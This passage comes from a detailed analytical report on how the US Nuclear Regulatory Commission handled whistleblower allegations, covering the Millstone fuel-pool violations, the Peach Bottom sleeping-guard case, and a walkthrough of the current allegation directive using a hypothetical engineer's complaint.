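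The other three workers lost their jobs in January 1996, when Northeast laid off 102 people. Two of them had past ties to a well-known Millstone whistleblower. Northeast had destroyed the rankings of the employees it kept, so the team could not compare those employees with the three who were laid off. However, colleagues confirmed that all three had performance problems, and the team found too little evidence of retaliation. That conclusion was reasonable, but a company should not benefit from destroying records that investigators need. A rule requiring companies to keep layoff records while a complaint is possible would have helped both sides.

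Although it had substantiated two cases, the team recommended no penalties, because the 1996 order had already dealt with the underlying problem. The commissioners were somewhat stricter, and on April 6, 1999, the NRC (1999) announced notices of violation against Northeast and a former vice president, whom it did not name, and letters of reprimand to four other managers. It did not fine the company, citing improvements since the violations. The NRC (2000) later withdrew one of the reprimands. The 1999 decision came more than five years after the demotions, so it did little to help the two supervisors in practice.

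Galatis does not appear to have been one of the workers in these cases. According to Christianity Today, colleagues left the cafeteria table when he sat down, and others spread a rumor that he was an alcoholic. He left Northeast in 1996 with a severance agreement and later entered a seminary.

### The notice of May 25, 1999

The NRC's main legal conclusions about the fuel pool are in a notice of violation that its regional administrator, Hubert Miller, sent to Northeast on May 25, 1999. The NRC treated the routine full-core offloads as acceptable, as it had at other plants, but cited Northeast for four violations related to starting them too early.

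| Violation | Date | Requirement | Could the NRC still impose a fine? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving fuel earlier than the safety analysis report assumed, without a written safety evaluation | August 1974 to April 1991 | 10 CFR 50.59, on changes to a plant | No |
| Using the shutdown cooling system to help cool the pool without a procedure | 1980 to 1991 | Quality assurance rules | No |
| Giving incomplete and inaccurate information in the application to store more fuel | June 24, 1988 | 10 CFR 50.9, on accurate information | No |
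| Leaving the dates of early offloads out of the event report | October 18, 1993 | 10 CFR 50.9 and the rule on event reports | Yes |

The NRC concluded that Northeast had acted in "careless disregard" of the agency's requirements because management had failed to set standards ensuring that people operated the plant as designed and promptly found and corrected any discrepancies. Under the NRC's enforcement policy, violations caused by this kind of carelessness counted as willful. The NRC therefore agreed with Galatis's petition that the violations were willful in the legal sense. It did not find that the company had knowingly broken the rules, or that particular managers had known the waiting times and decided to ignore them.

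The NRC also weighed the lack of actual harm against both the risks of working without procedures and its need for accurate information. It classified the four violations together as a Severity Level III problem, for which it would normally consider a fine.

The NRC had only five years to impose a fine. The early offloads had ended by April 7, 1991, so the time limit expired in April 1996, nine days after the Office of Investigations finished its work. The limit for the 1988 application had expired before the investigation began. The NRC could still impose a fine only for the 1993 event report, because Northeast waived the limit on October 15, 1998, three days before it would have expired.

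The NRC decided that it would not have fined the company even if it had been free to. The $2.1 million penalty had covered the same underlying problems, Northeast had kept the reactors shut for about two years to fix them, and it had replaced nearly all of its management. The decision was reasonable, since another fine would have punished new managers for problems they were already correcting. However, a regulator that takes this long can no longer impose a fine even when one is warranted.

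| Starting point | Time until the notice of May 25, 1999 |
|---|---|
| Galatis's memo, June 1992 | Nearly 7 years |
| Start of the NRC investigation, May 6, 1994 | 5 years and 19 days |
| End of the NRC investigation, March 29, 1996 | Nearly 3 years and 2 months |

The investigation took less than two years. Most of the remaining time passed after the investigators finished, and Miller did not explain this delay in his letter. A criminal investigation of Millstone was under way for much of this period, so the NRC may have been waiting for prosecutors. It may also have given the case low priority because Northeast had already changed how it refueled. Neither reason would explain why the agency let the time limit on the offloads expire in 1996 without seeking a waiver like the one it obtained in 1998.

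On July 27, nearly four years after Galatis filed his petition, the NRC (1999) issued its final reply. It said the May notice had "in effect" granted his request for penalties. It no longer saw any need to suspend or revoke the Millstone 1 license, because the reactor had closed permanently.

### The criminal plea

On September 27, 1999, Northeast pleaded guilty in federal court to 19 violations of the Atomic Energy Act and six of the Clean Water Act, and agreed to pay $10 million in fines and other compensation, according to the NRC. Nuclear Engineering International also reported 25 counts, split between two subsidiaries of Northeast Utilities. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Connecticut's *Binding Plea Agreement* (1999) fits this total, since it numbers the water pollution charges from 20 upward. Grist reported 23 felonies, probably a mistake or a different way of counting,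 and said the company also received three years' probation.

The false statements to the NRC concerned the qualifications of people applying for licenses to operate the reactors. These were serious offenses because an unqualified operator could make an accident worse. But the case had little to do with the fuel pool and did not confirm Galatis's allegations. Michael Morris, the chief executive of Northeast Utilities, acknowledged that the company had "failed to live up to what was required of us," according to Providence Business News' *Northeast Utilities admits violations, promises reforms*.

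### A vindicated warning or an expensive paperwork violation

The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Containment Design Flaw at DC Cook Nuclear Plant* reports that the NRC's investigations "substantiated the allegations" and revealed that Northeast's other Connecticut reactors might have similar problems. Much of this is right, as the four violations show, and Galatis was right to insist on a calculation.

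He was not right about everything. The NRC rejected the claim that routine full-core offloads violated the license, and did not find that the company had deliberately deceived it about them. A defender of Northeast could therefore argue that old documentation errors, which had harmed nobody, cost at least $1 billion.

"Documentation errors" fairly describes part of the case, particularly the application and the event report. The phrase fits the cooling arrangement less well, because operators relied on that arrangement for years without a procedure or a calculation of what an equipment failure would do after an early offload. The pool never overheated, partly because of good luck.

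The argument about cost is weaker still, because fixing the pool did not require a long shutdown. Even Galatis estimated that the fix would cost no more than $15 million, and Northeast had made the main changes by November 1995. The federal fines also added little, since the $2.1 million penalty and the $10 million plea together came to about 1% of $1 billion. Most of the cost came from keeping three reactors idle while the company corrected hundreds of other problems and showed that it could deal with employees' concerns.

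Whether the shutdown was worth the cost therefore depends mainly on those other problems. Many may have been document errors that posed little danger, and the NRC might have let Northeast correct some of them with the reactors running. Others, such as the frozen drain line at Millstone 2, had already affected safety equipment. Northeast did not know how many more such faults there were until it compared the plant with its design, so in 1996 the NRC had good reason to require that comparison before a restart.

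## New allegation rules and their failure at Peach Bottom, 1996 to 2010

While Northeast was repairing Millstone, the NRC was changing how it handled workers' concerns at every plant. Most of these changes had started before George Galatis's case became public. James Lieberman's review team had recommended them in January 1994. In February 1995, six months before Galatis filed his petition, the NRC created the post of Agency Allegation Advisor, a full-time senior official who oversees the whole allegation program. Millstone may have sped up the remaining reforms.

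### The rules of 1996

On May 1, 1996, the NRC issued a policy statement on workers' freedom to raise safety concerns without retaliation. GAO's *Nuclear Employee Safety Concerns* (1997), a report on how the NRC and the Department of Labor protected such workers, summarizes the statement. The commissioners stressed that licensees must maintain a workplace where employees are comfortable raising concerns. They did not require the "holding period" that Lieberman's team had proposed, in which a company would keep paying a worker who alleged retaliation. If a company offered one voluntarily, the NRC would count it in the company's favor when deciding on a penalty. Some allegers complained that the commissioners had set out responsibilities for licensees but none for the NRC.

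A second policy statement that month covered the protection of allegers' identities. Under a draft revision of the agency's allegations directive, circulated with NRC's *Management of Agreement State Allegations and Concerns* (2001), staff could disclose a name outside the agency if the alleger did not object, or if an overriding safety issue, a court order or an investigation of wrongdoing made it necessary. They could also disclose it to inform Congress or another agency, to support an enforcement hearing, or if the alleger's own actions had defeated the purpose of secrecy.

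Other changes dealt with long-standing complaints from allegers. Under new procedures, staff had to write to an alleger within 30 days of receiving the allegation, every six months after that, and within 30 days of finishing the investigation. The NRC also opened a hotline. The new advisor's office published its first annual report in September 1996 and had completed two rounds of audits by early 1997. In April 1996 the commissioners directed the Office of Investigations to investigate every high-priority retaliation allegation without waiting for the Department of Labor. The share of new cases ranked as high priority rose from 37 percent in May to 81 percent in July, but by December the office still lacked the extra staff it needed.

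The NRC also reviewed fuel pool practice at other plants, and accepted routine full-core offloads there.

### GAO's assessment

Representative John Dingell and Senator Joseph Lieberman had asked GAO whether the two agencies adequately protected nuclear workers. GAO analyzed retaliation cases closed between October 1993 and June 1996, visited two plants, and interviewed officials, lawyers and ten workers who had filed complaints. It did not audit how the agencies carried out the reforms, so its report is better evidence of what the procedures required than of how well they worked. The case records did show, though, how long workers waited for the Department of Labor.

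| Stage at the Department of Labor | Cases | Average time | Limit the NRC was proposing | Share within that limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial investigation | 164 | 128 days | 120 days | 62% |
| Judge's recommended decision | 118 | 271 days | 240 days | 56% |
| Secretary's final decision | 217 | 3.3 years in fiscal 1994, 1.3 years in fiscal 1996 | 90 days | 27% |

The final stage had improved most, because Labor had cleared a backlog. Labor's offices used separate databases and different case numbers, so nobody could tell how long a typical case took from start to finish. The NRC's own files were missing 22 of the 217 final decisions. Only one of the 22 was a finding of discrimination, but the missing decisions mattered because the NRC sometimes waited for Labor's decision while its five-year time limit for imposing fines was running.

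The new tracking system had similar gaps. It covered the regional offices and the two main headquarters offices, but did not yet include data from the NRC's investigators, its enforcement office or the Department of Labor. The NRC also had no systematic record of settlements, although a third of the cases that reached the Secretary of Labor were settled. A company could therefore settle one complaint after another without anyone at the agency noticing a pattern. The NRC (1997) acknowledged that its staff could count the allegations they received but had no comparable figures for concerns that companies resolved internally.

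GAO was most concerned that the NRC did not know whether workers felt free to speak. Lieberman's team had recommended a survey, but the agency decided against it, partly because of the cost. It had sent a feedback form to 145 allegers and received 44 replies, but had not yet decided whether to use the form routinely. After a finding of discrimination, the NRC wrote to the licensee asking what the company would do to reassure other workers, but it did little to check the answers. It also declined to seek the maximum fine of $500,000 a day that the team had wanted. Allegers disagreed about whether even that fine would deter a company, and some thought only shutting down a plant would.

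GAO recommended deadlines for all three stages at Labor, a complete tracking system, and a survey or another systematic way to learn what workers thought. These recommendations all concerned retaliation. GAO did not examine how well the NRC checked the safety concerns themselves, or what happened when the NRC asked a licensee to investigate one. Lieberman's team had kept the practice of referring concerns to licensees despite allegers' objections, and the 1999 version of the NRC's directive encouraged it.

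### The letter about sleeping guards

In late March 2007 the NRC's resident inspectors at Exelon's Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania received a letter from a former security manager for Wackenhut, the contractor that supplied the plant's guards. He wrote that guards worn out by overtime and 12-hour shifts were napping for 10 to 15 minutes or longer. He said they woke for radio checks and went back to sleep, and colleagues woke those who would otherwise have missed a call.

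The manager said guards slept in the bullet-resistant observation towers and elsewhere. He suggested installing cameras in the towers and in the "staging area," also called the ready room, where guards not on patrol could rest but had to be ready to respond. He explained that ordinary checks had failed before. When the NRC passed complaints to the licensee, he wrote, the company surveyed the guards, who kept quiet because they feared retaliation. He asked the NRC not to contact him and not to tell Exelon or Wackenhut about the letter.

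The NRC Office of the Inspector General and agency staff later conducted separate investigations into how the agency had handled the letter. The staff published its findings as *Review Team Findings with Respect to Inattentive Security Officers at Peach Bottom* (2008). The letter reached the NRC's regional office on March 27, and an Allegation Review Board met two days later. An engineer had looked up three allegations from 2005 about the plant's guards, including one about sleeping in the towers, and the NRC had not substantiated any of them. He also thought the manager had contradicted himself by writing both that guards in the towers were out of sight and that colleagues had seen them asleep, but nobody asked the manager to explain.

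The board decided that the concerns posed no immediate safety issue. At a second meeting, on April 11, it decided to refer them to Exelon. The engineer later asked the Inspector General's investigators how many times the NRC should review the same unsubstantiated allegations. That is a fair question for an office with limited staff, but the NRC had only been unable to confirm the claims earlier, and the manager had just given a plausible reason why.

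### What the NRC asked Exelon, and what Exelon did

The regional office wrote to Exelon on April 30. Its letter left out some of the details that would have helped an investigator most.

| In the manager's letter | In the NRC's letter to Exelon | In Exelon's inquiry |
|---|---|---|
| Guards sleep in the towers and other areas; the NRC should watch the staging area | Guards sleep in the towers "and other areas" | Investigators concentrated on the towers and never visited the ready room |
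| Guards wake each other for radio checks | Not mentioned | Exelon cited radio checks as a safeguard |
| Guards keep quiet in surveys because they fear retaliation | Guards fear retaliation from Exelon management | Investigators interviewed five Exelon managers and nine guards, none from the team where guards were sleeping |

The staff had probably kept the letter vague to protect the manager and his sources. One of Exelon's investigators told the Inspector General that the company might have approached the inquiry differently if the letter had been more detailed.

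Exelon replied on May 30 that it had not substantiated any of the concerns. Its two investigators came from corporate headquarters and did not report to the plant's managers. They cited the radio checks, a rule that guards stand up and walk around about every 15 minutes, supervisors' visits at least twice a shift, and "random observations" of the towers. They also found that average working hours were below the NRC's limits, though a few guards could still have been exhausted. Exelon enclosed no supporting documents.

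The NRC inspector who reviewed the reply noticed some of its weaknesses. He thought random radio checks were the only feasible way to catch someone sleeping in a tower, because supervisors could hardly surprise a guard there. He phoned the plant on June 11 to ask how the checks worked, and the answer satisfied him. The NRC therefore relied on radio checks even though the manager had written that guards got through them by waking each other. The staff also did not ask how Exelon carried out random observations that they believed were generally impossible. The branch chief explained that he did not question a licensee's integrity unless he had a reason to.

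The regional office closed the allegation as unsubstantiated on August 22, 148 days after receiving it. The NRC's goal was to close 80 percent of technical allegations within 150 days, so the case counted toward that goal.

### The video

On September 10, a reporter from WCBS, a New York television station, told the regional office that he had a video of inattentive guards at Peach Bottom, but he would not give details. A review board met that day, before anyone at the NRC had seen the video, and this time treated the matter as potentially significant. The NRC alerted Exelon within hours, and the resident inspectors began checking on guards at night.

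The Inspector General found the two assessments inconsistent, since the concerns were similar and less than six months apart. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group in Washington, called them "incompetent" instead. The NRC began to act after a phone call about the video, before the broadcast. The board may have reacted to the prospect of proof or of publicity, and the record does not show which mattered more.

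NRC staff saw the video on September 19 or 20 (the two investigations differ by a day) and set up a special inspection on September 20. The inspectors confirmed that a guard had filmed ten colleagues asleep, all on one team, on four occasions between March and August. The ten were in the ready room, behind a locked door, with a file cabinet blocking the view from outside. The inspectors concluded that the sleeping had weakened parts of the plant's defenses but had not significantly reduced its overall security.

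Exelon decided by the end of September to drop Wackenhut and employ its own guards. In December the NRC required every reactor licensee to explain how it kept guards alert. It also fined Exelon $65,000. In *Peter Stockton's Comments to NRC's Regulatory Information Conference Seminar*, Stockton, an investigator at POGO, considered the fine too small to deter anyone. He added that in 2006 Exelon had turned down Wackenhut's request to spend $150,000 improving the ready room.

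Kerry Beal, the guard who made the video, refused to answer Exelon's questions unless the NRC was present. According to POGO's *Whistleblower Demands NRC Commission Conducts Investigation of Security Violations*, his lawyers later alleged that Exelon had ignored his first reports and that both Exelon and the NRC had retaliated against him after he went public.

The NRC staff held two board meetings on the manager's letter, wrote to the licensee, reviewed the answer and closed the file on time. POGO accused the NRC of ignoring the letter for nearly six months, the Associated Press reported, but "ignoring" is not quite right. The staff's actions make the failure more troubling, because faster work or stricter deadlines would not have prevented it.

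### Where the process failed

Under the directive then in force, staff were not supposed to refer allegations against a licensee's management to that licensee. The manager had alleged that guards feared retaliation from Exelon's managers, and that those managers knew about the sleeping and were not dealing with it properly. The Inspector General concluded that the regional office should not have referred either concern, and that it should have given weight to the manager's request for secrecy and his warning that Exelon's earlier efforts had failed.

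The NRC review team disagreed. It found that the staff had followed the process for the concerns about sleeping and retaliation, and that their mistake on the remaining concern was accepting Exelon's answer too easily. Lisamarie Jarriel, the Agency Allegation Advisor, defended the referral. She argued that the NRC had written to senior executives far removed from the guards, and had taken the suggestions of deliberate wrongdoing out of its letter. She also classed the sleeping as an overriding safety issue, which the NRC could refer to a licensee regardless of the usual restrictions.

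That last argument is hard to accept, and the Inspector General had the better case. The board had twice decided that there was no immediate safety issue, and the regional office waited 34 days before telling Exelon. Writing to senior executives gave the inquiry some independence from the plant, but Exelon was still judging its own managers.

The decision not to contact the manager did at least as much damage. The Office of Investigations would not look into whether managers were tolerating the sleeping, because the letter contained no names or dates. The NRC lacked these details because nobody had asked him for them. The staff were honoring his request not to be contacted, partly so that he would be willing to come forward again. He told the Inspector General's investigators that he had wondered whether the NRC would call, and that he could have named guards who would confirm his account.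 The NRC's reviewers later recognized that a private call would not have revealed his identity to anyone. Because of his request, he also received no closing letter, so he had no chance to point out what Exelon had missed.

The NRC also missed a simpler opportunity. On the day the regional office wrote to Exelon, four NRC inspectors began a week-long security inspection at Peach Bottom, during which they toured three of the towers. Two of them knew about the allegation, but only because one had attended the first board meeting. Nobody had asked the team to look for sleeping guards. The board had also given no instructions to the resident inspectors, who had originally received the manager's letter.

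The NRC review team doubted that doing more would have changed the result. Guards still denied everything when the special inspection team interviewed them, and the resident inspectors' night checks in September found nobody asleep. But by then Exelon knew about the video and the guards had good reason to be careful, so these findings are weak evidence of what the NRC could have learned in April. Resident inspectors at two other plants, Indian Point and Beaver Valley, had found inattentive guards on routine tours that year, though the locked ready room would have made this harder at Peach Bottom. Calling the manager would have taken almost no effort and offered the best chance of success, since he had names to give and a guard at the plant was already filming.

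### The panel's lessons and the 2010 directive

A panel of senior executives, chaired by Bruce Mallett, reported to the commissioners on March 5, 2008, according to NRC's *Commission Action Memoranda (COMs and COMSECYs) for 2008*. Interim guidance followed, and the NRC (2009) presented it at a public meeting on February 13, 2009. Under the guidance:

- staff contact every alleger who has left contact details, even one who asked them not to;
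- a board considers inspection, investigation, a request for information or a combination, and takes into account any poor answers the licensee has given before;
- the licensee must describe its investigators' independence and qualifications, explain how it chose the people it interviewed, and supply the questions;
- the licensee calls the NRC at the start of its inquiry, so that both understand what the allegation covers;
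- NRC staff use a checklist to review the answer and verify parts of it independently.

The guidance on contacting allegers was the most contentious. The NRC held that its need for information outweighed an alleger's wish to be left alone, and it asked the audience whether this was appropriate. It also asked how staff should tell anonymous callers that the agency could see their phone numbers. Workers who learn this may decide not to call, so the agency could get more detail about some allegations but never hear others.

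NRC Chairman Gregory Jaczko approved a revised directive, *Management of Allegations* (2010), on November 15. It was the first full revision since February 1999 and incorporated the panel's recommendations. It corrected the lapse of April 2007 by requiring managers to tell resident inspectors about open allegations at their plant, and visiting inspectors about those in the areas they were due to inspect.

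The NRC also changed its policy on referrals. In 1999 it had told staff to refer "as many allegations as possible" to licensees. From 2010 staff were to request information about "selected allegations, if appropriate." The agency has since developed that policy into the more detailed limits it applies today. The 2001 draft had already used the phrase "selected allegations," so the 2010 change was smaller than it looks. The NRC had made referral less automatic but intended to keep it.

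### Who should investigate

POGO wanted the opposite of the 1999 rule. In a letter to Jarriel after the 2009 meeting, Stockton and his colleague Ingrid Drake urged the NRC to refer "as few allegations as possible." They argued that a worker who goes to the regulator usually has a reason for not relying on the company, and that a company investigating its own management has a conflict of interest. Unlike a licensee, the NRC can also compel testimony and documents. Many guards already believed the agency was too close to the companies. Independent investigations would help change that belief and reduce the risk of exposing the alleger.

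Stockton and Drake accepted that the NRC must tell a licensee about an immediate danger, and that their proposal would require more staff. They also objected to the way the NRC used old cases. They thought staff should compare a new allegation with earlier ones to see what was different, but should not disbelieve the next person because an earlier allegation was not substantiated. The engineer at Peach Bottom had acknowledged that he may have been less sensitive to the letter because the manager's earlier concerns had not been substantiated.

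The NRC had made its case for referring allegations to licensees in early 2008, a year before POGO's letter. In a statement on sleeping guards, the NRC (2008) said that plant operators "are responsible for ensuring the capability and quality of the security force." The NRC review team added that licensees have ready access to the people and records involved and can usually deal with a problem promptly. Workload was also a factor, since the regional office responsible for Peach Bottom convened about 350 review boards in 2007. The inspector who handled Exelon's reply said the NRC lacked the resources to routinely verify what licensees told it.

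These are good reasons to ask a licensee about a faulty pump or a missing calculation, where NRC staff can check the answer against records. They are much weaker when the allegation is that managers know about a problem and are not dealing with it. Access to witnesses helps little if they are afraid of the people questioning them, and Exelon had a reason to find nothing wrong because it was responsible for the guards. POGO's proposal would have prevented the mistake at Peach Bottom, but it would also have sent inspectors after many routine concerns that a company could resolve faster. The 1999 directive already had a rule against referring allegations about management, which would have solved the problem with less work for inspectors, but the regional office did not follow it.

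## How the NRC handles an allegation today, step by step

The NRC sets out its procedure for handling allegations in Management Directive 8.8. It approved the latest version on January 25, 2024, replacing one from December 2016. *Volume 8*, an index of the NRC's oversight directives, lists the 2024 version as active, but the agency last updated that index in February 2024. The NRC can also change the procedure between revisions by issuing interim memos.

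The directive's office names are out of date. In 2024 the Office of Enforcement ran the allegation program, and the Office of Investigations was separate. The NRC's *Office of the Chief Nuclear Reactor Inspector* (April 2026) describes a plan to split the enforcement and allegations staff between the nuclear materials office and a new chief inspector's office. The investigators would become a division under the chief inspector. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Reorganization Aligns Staff to Changes in Commission's Strategic Direction* (2026) reported that the NRC expected to make the change by mid-summer. A September letter from Senator Murray and Representative Kaptur, published by the Senate Appropriations Committee, describes the reorganization as complete.

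The directive does not mention Millstone or Peach Bottom, but some of its rules come from the panel that reviewed Peach Bottom. Others closely match a failure at one of the two plants, though the match alone does not show that the failure prompted the rule.

### The call

Suppose an engineer named Ellen has found that an emergency cooling pump at her plant delivers less water than the safety analysis report assumes. She also believes that technicians signed off on monthly pump tests they never ran. Forty days ago, shortly after she wrote up the problem, her manager moved her to a lesser job. She phones an NRC regional office and reaches a budget clerk.

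Any NRC employee, including the clerk, can take the allegation. New employees normally learn how within 30 days of starting, and staff in the regions and the main headquarters offices repeat the training every two years. Staff may also recognize an allegation in a newspaper, a broadcast or a social media post.

The NRC sets no threshold for accepting a concern that meets its definition of an allegation. The definition excludes a problem already in the company's corrective action system, unless the person raising it can explain why the company has not handled it properly or will not. It also excludes what a licensee's employee tells NRC staff in an official capacity, unless the information involves wrongdoing or the employee is unhappy with the company's response.

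The exclusion for official conversations leaves a gap that mattered at Millstone, where James Andersen heard about George Galatis's concern from the company's licensing director. Better training should make a project manager more likely to ask whether an engineer disagrees with the company. But a licensing director satisfied with the company's position could still describe the problem to the NRC without triggering the allegation process.

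Ellen asks whether she can speak off the record. The clerk has to tell her that the NRC accepts all information officially and acts on it as appropriate. The clerk then asks for her name, her contact information and as much detail as possible about her concern, and explains how far the NRC can protect her identity.

If Ellen would not leave a number, the clerk would write down the one on the caller ID and tell her so. Following a script in the directive, the employee says that the NRC respects the caller's wish to remain anonymous, then asks whether it may call that number in the rare case that public safety requires it. Staff should report any sign that the practice is harming the program, but they are unlikely to hear from people who decide not to call because of it. The 24-hour emergency line is even less private because the agency records calls to it, according to the NRC's *Report a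 Safety or Security Concern*.

Some people give their names but ask the NRC not to contact them, as the former security manager at Peach Bottom did. An NRC employee who receives such a request by phone or in person explains the advantages of staying in touch. If the request comes in writing, the review board can have staff try to reach the person, preferably by phone and away from work. Staff use the conversation to fill in missing details and ask whether the person objects to the NRC questioning the licensee. If the person still refuses contact, the agency sends no letters and does not try again unless it needs more information to ensure public safety.

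The board may still decide against such a call, which nobody made at Peach Bottom, but it must record the decision in the file.

The clerk writes up Ellen's call and should send it to the region's allegation coordinator within five calendar days. From then until a review board meets, staff generally may not look into whether Ellen is right or discuss her concern with the plant. This rule would have restricted Andersen's conversations with Northeast if anyone had recognized Galatis's concern as an allegation.

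The exception is an overriding safety issue, which the clerk's supervisor and the coordinator check for first. The directive defines it as an actual or potential threat to public health, safety or security that is immediate, significant or both, and calls for timely action by the licensee. Ellen's plant has a second pump that works properly, so they decide her concern can wait for the board. If both pumps were too weak, NRC managers could alert the plant at once and convene the board as soon as possible.

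Much depends on this judgment, and the definition leaves plenty of room for disagreement, as the NRC's conflicting views of the sleeping guards at Peach Bottom showed.

### The Allegation Review Board

The board should normally first meet within 30 calendar days of the NRC receiving the allegation. Headquarters guidance from 1990 allowed about three weeks. Ellen's board meets on day 20.

A director or other senior manager from the responsible office chairs the board. The other required members are the allegation coordinator and at least one more responsible person from that office. When an allegation involves possible wrongdoing or retaliation, an investigator and an NRC lawyer should also attend. If either is absent, that person must review the board's decisions afterward and say whether the board needs to discuss them further. The directive does not include the alleger or anyone from outside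 the agency as a board member.

The board judges the safety significance of each concern separately. It can order an inspection or a technical review, ask the licensee or another NRC office for information, obtain another agency's findings, or bring in the Office of Investigations. It can also combine these steps. It assigns the work to particular staff, with estimated completion dates, and the chair makes the final decision.

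| Ellen's concern | What her board decides |
|---|---|
| The pump delivers too little water | An inspector will look at the pump on a routine visit; the board postpones any request to the company |
| Technicians signed for tests they did not run | The Office of Investigations will open a case |
| Her manager moved her to a lesser job | The NRC will offer mediation before it investigates |

The minutes must record who attended, how the board judged each concern and the reasons for every decision. They go into the allegation file, where the Agency Allegation Advisor can examine them when assessing each regional office every two years. Written reasons make it harder for a board to dismiss a concern just because earlier ones came to nothing, as may have happened at Peach Bottom. But an assessor may not read the minutes until long after the decision, and the directive does not provide for sending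 them to Ellen.

The board also considers any upcoming license decision for the same plant. Staff assess any concerns they do not expect to resolve before the decision and recommend whether to delay or restrict the license. A concern need not delay the decision if it does not affect the findings the NRC must make. The agency might therefore still have granted the November 1995 amendment for Millstone 1 while investigating the company's past conduct. The NRC has had a policy on late allegations since 1985, before the Millstone case.

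### Asking the licensee for information

Under the directive, staff are to ask the licensee for information "whenever possible and appropriate," wording that is closer to the 1999 policy on referrals than to the 2010 one. The NRC's reasons are that the licensee has ready access to people and records, and that its answer shows how it treats its employees' concerns.

Unless there is an overriding safety issue, a board would generally not send a request under any of these four conditions:

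- Staff cannot give the licensee enough detail without exposing the alleger, and the alleger has not accepted that risk.
- The licensee could use what it learns to compromise an investigation or inspection.
- The allegation is against senior management, or against the people who would normally receive the request, so an independent and effective evaluation is unlikely.
- The information came from a federal or state agency that does not want the licensee to have it.

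Ellen's board postpones its request because a letter about the pump would draw attention to the test records, and somebody might alter them before investigators could copy them. The inspector who looks at the pump does not tell the company that the visit is related to an allegation. Investigators soon copy the records. On day 75 the board meets again and decides to send the request.

The condition about senior management is the most relevant to Peach Bottom, but it might not have prevented that mistake. The 2007 rule covered a licensee's management in general, while the 2024 version covers senior managers and whoever would receive the request. A board could decide that a claim about shift supervisors falls outside the 2024 version, or that executives at headquarters are far enough from the plant to investigate fairly. The Agency Allegation Advisor made a similar argument about Exelon.

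The board also considers the plant's history of allegations, how well the company has answered earlier requests, and whether an NRC inspection would be better. Staff must make all reasonable efforts to tell Ellen before they send a request. The board takes her opinion into account, but she cannot veto the request.

These restrictions do not apply to an overriding safety issue. Staff normally phone the licensee, confirm the problem in writing and try to tell the alleger, but they do not wait for the alleger's opinion. If the call could damage an investigation, the investigators explain the likely effect, and the office responsible for the allegation decides whether the danger justifies the call. The exception is sensible because only the licensee can repair a pump or shut down a reactor immediately, and secrecy does not protect an alleger who is in danger from the same fault.

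The letter to Ellen's company describes the concern without naming her and asks for a written report. The company must still meet the 2009 guidance's requirements on reviewers and interviews, which Exelon would have found difficult to meet. It must also justify the size of any sample of documents or equipment, and report any possible violation it finds.

NRC staff then review the company's answer, and they should verify parts of it by other means. The directive lists several acceptable methods:

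- checking that the documents and calculations the company cites exist and apply to the problem;
- reviewing recent inspection results on the same subject;
- asking the company follow-up questions;
- carrying out an independent inspection or technical review.

Asking follow-up questions is much weaker than the other methods, because the company is still the only source. The phone call that satisfied the NRC's inspector at Peach Bottom could count as verification today.

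Ellen's company replies that the pump delivers less water than the safety analysis report assumes, but that the flow is still sufficient, and it encloses a calculation. An NRC engineer finds that the calculation assumes colder river water than the report does. NRC staff should tell the company that its answer is inadequate, and can then request another review or do the work themselves. In this case they do their own calculation and substantiate Ellen's concern about the pump.

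### Investigating a willful violation

Ellen's claim about the tests goes to the Office of Investigations because signing for a test that nobody ran may be wrongdoing. The NRC calls a violation wrongdoing when somebody commits it deliberately or through careless disregard of the requirements. It applied the same standard to Northeast in 1999. Staff draft a notice of violation to show the investigators which rule the technicians may have willfully broken.

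If Ellen had given no names or dates, the board would first have told staff to ask her for more details. It could also have asked the investigators to help with interviews before opening a full case. The NRC normally tries to get details from the alleger, an inspection or these interviews before it considers asking the company. This rule closely addresses the failure at Peach Bottom, where nobody asked the manager for the missing details.

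The board gives each investigation a high, normal or low priority, which managers can change later. The criteria are in the NRC's *Allegation Manual* (2016), a longer guide for staff, rather than in the directive. Investigators do preliminary work during a 90-day evaluation phase, then estimate a completion date if they continue. They may end a case early because of what they have found, its low priority or a shortage of investigators.

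An office that disagrees with the investigators about the need for a case, its priority or its schedule can appeal to senior management, and ultimately to the NRC's executive director. But the directive sets no deadline for completing an investigation and does not mention the five-year limit on fines, which the NRC let expire for Millstone's early offloads. A regulator could avoid that mistake by recording the expiry date when it opens a case and requiring a decision well before then.

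Ellen's case could take even longer if investigators confirm that the technicians falsified the records. The NRC must then inform the Department of Justice, which may consider criminal charges. If Justice accepts the case, the NRC generally waits until Justice has finished before continuing its own investigation, imposing any penalty or closing the allegation. The agency's Enforcement Policy governs the penalties, and a revised version took effect on February 27 (NRC, 2026).

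The 2026 reorganization also affects the investigators' independence. According to the NRC, they now work within the chief inspector's office and serve the licensing offices from there, and about 70 percent of their work concerns reactors. The agency expects licensing, inspection and enforcement to collaborate more closely, but says it may lose some of the efficiency of a central enforcement office. Closer collaboration could speed up cases like Ellen's, but the regional administrators, whose offices handle most concerns about particular plants, report to the same chief inspector. If a region thinks a case deserves less effort than the investigators think it does, their common boss may settle the dispute before anyone outside the inspection program hears of it.

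### Retaliation and early mediation

The board handles Ellen's transfer differently because it may be retaliation. With a lawyer's help, the board decides whether she has made what the directive calls a *prima facie* showing. She has to provide facts indicating that:

1. she took part in a protected activity, such as telling her employer or the NRC about a possible violation;
2. her employer took an adverse action against her;
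3. the people responsible for that action knew about her protected activity;
4. the activity was at least part of the reason for the action.

Ellen reported the pump, lost her position and can show that her manager had read her report. She has no direct evidence of the motive, but she had good performance reviews and was transferred only two weeks after the report. The board accepts this as enough, because at this stage the facts only have to support a reasonable inference of retaliation. That is a lower standard than the reasonable expectation of proof that the 1999 review team applied to the Millstone cases. "Adverse action" is a broad term that includes a missed routine raise, a lower performance rating or a verbal warning, as well as dismissal. A colleague cannot make the complaint for Ellen, since the directive excludes third-party claims of discrimination.

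The NRC now has to offer her early mediation, which it calls Early Alternative Dispute Resolution. A neutral mediator helps her and her employer look for a settlement before any investigation starts. Both sides take part voluntarily, and they may use the company's own dispute process instead. Under the directive, exceptions should be rare, and the director of enforcement must approve them.

| Result of the offer | What the NRC does next |
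|---|---|
| The two sides settle | Its lawyers check the agreement for terms that unlawfully restrict the worker; if there are none, the NRC does not investigate the retaliation or penalize the company for it |
| The worker declines, the company does not respond, or the talks fail | Staff confirm that the worker wants to take part, and the Office of Investigations opens a case |
| The worker does not respond | The board discusses closing the complaint |

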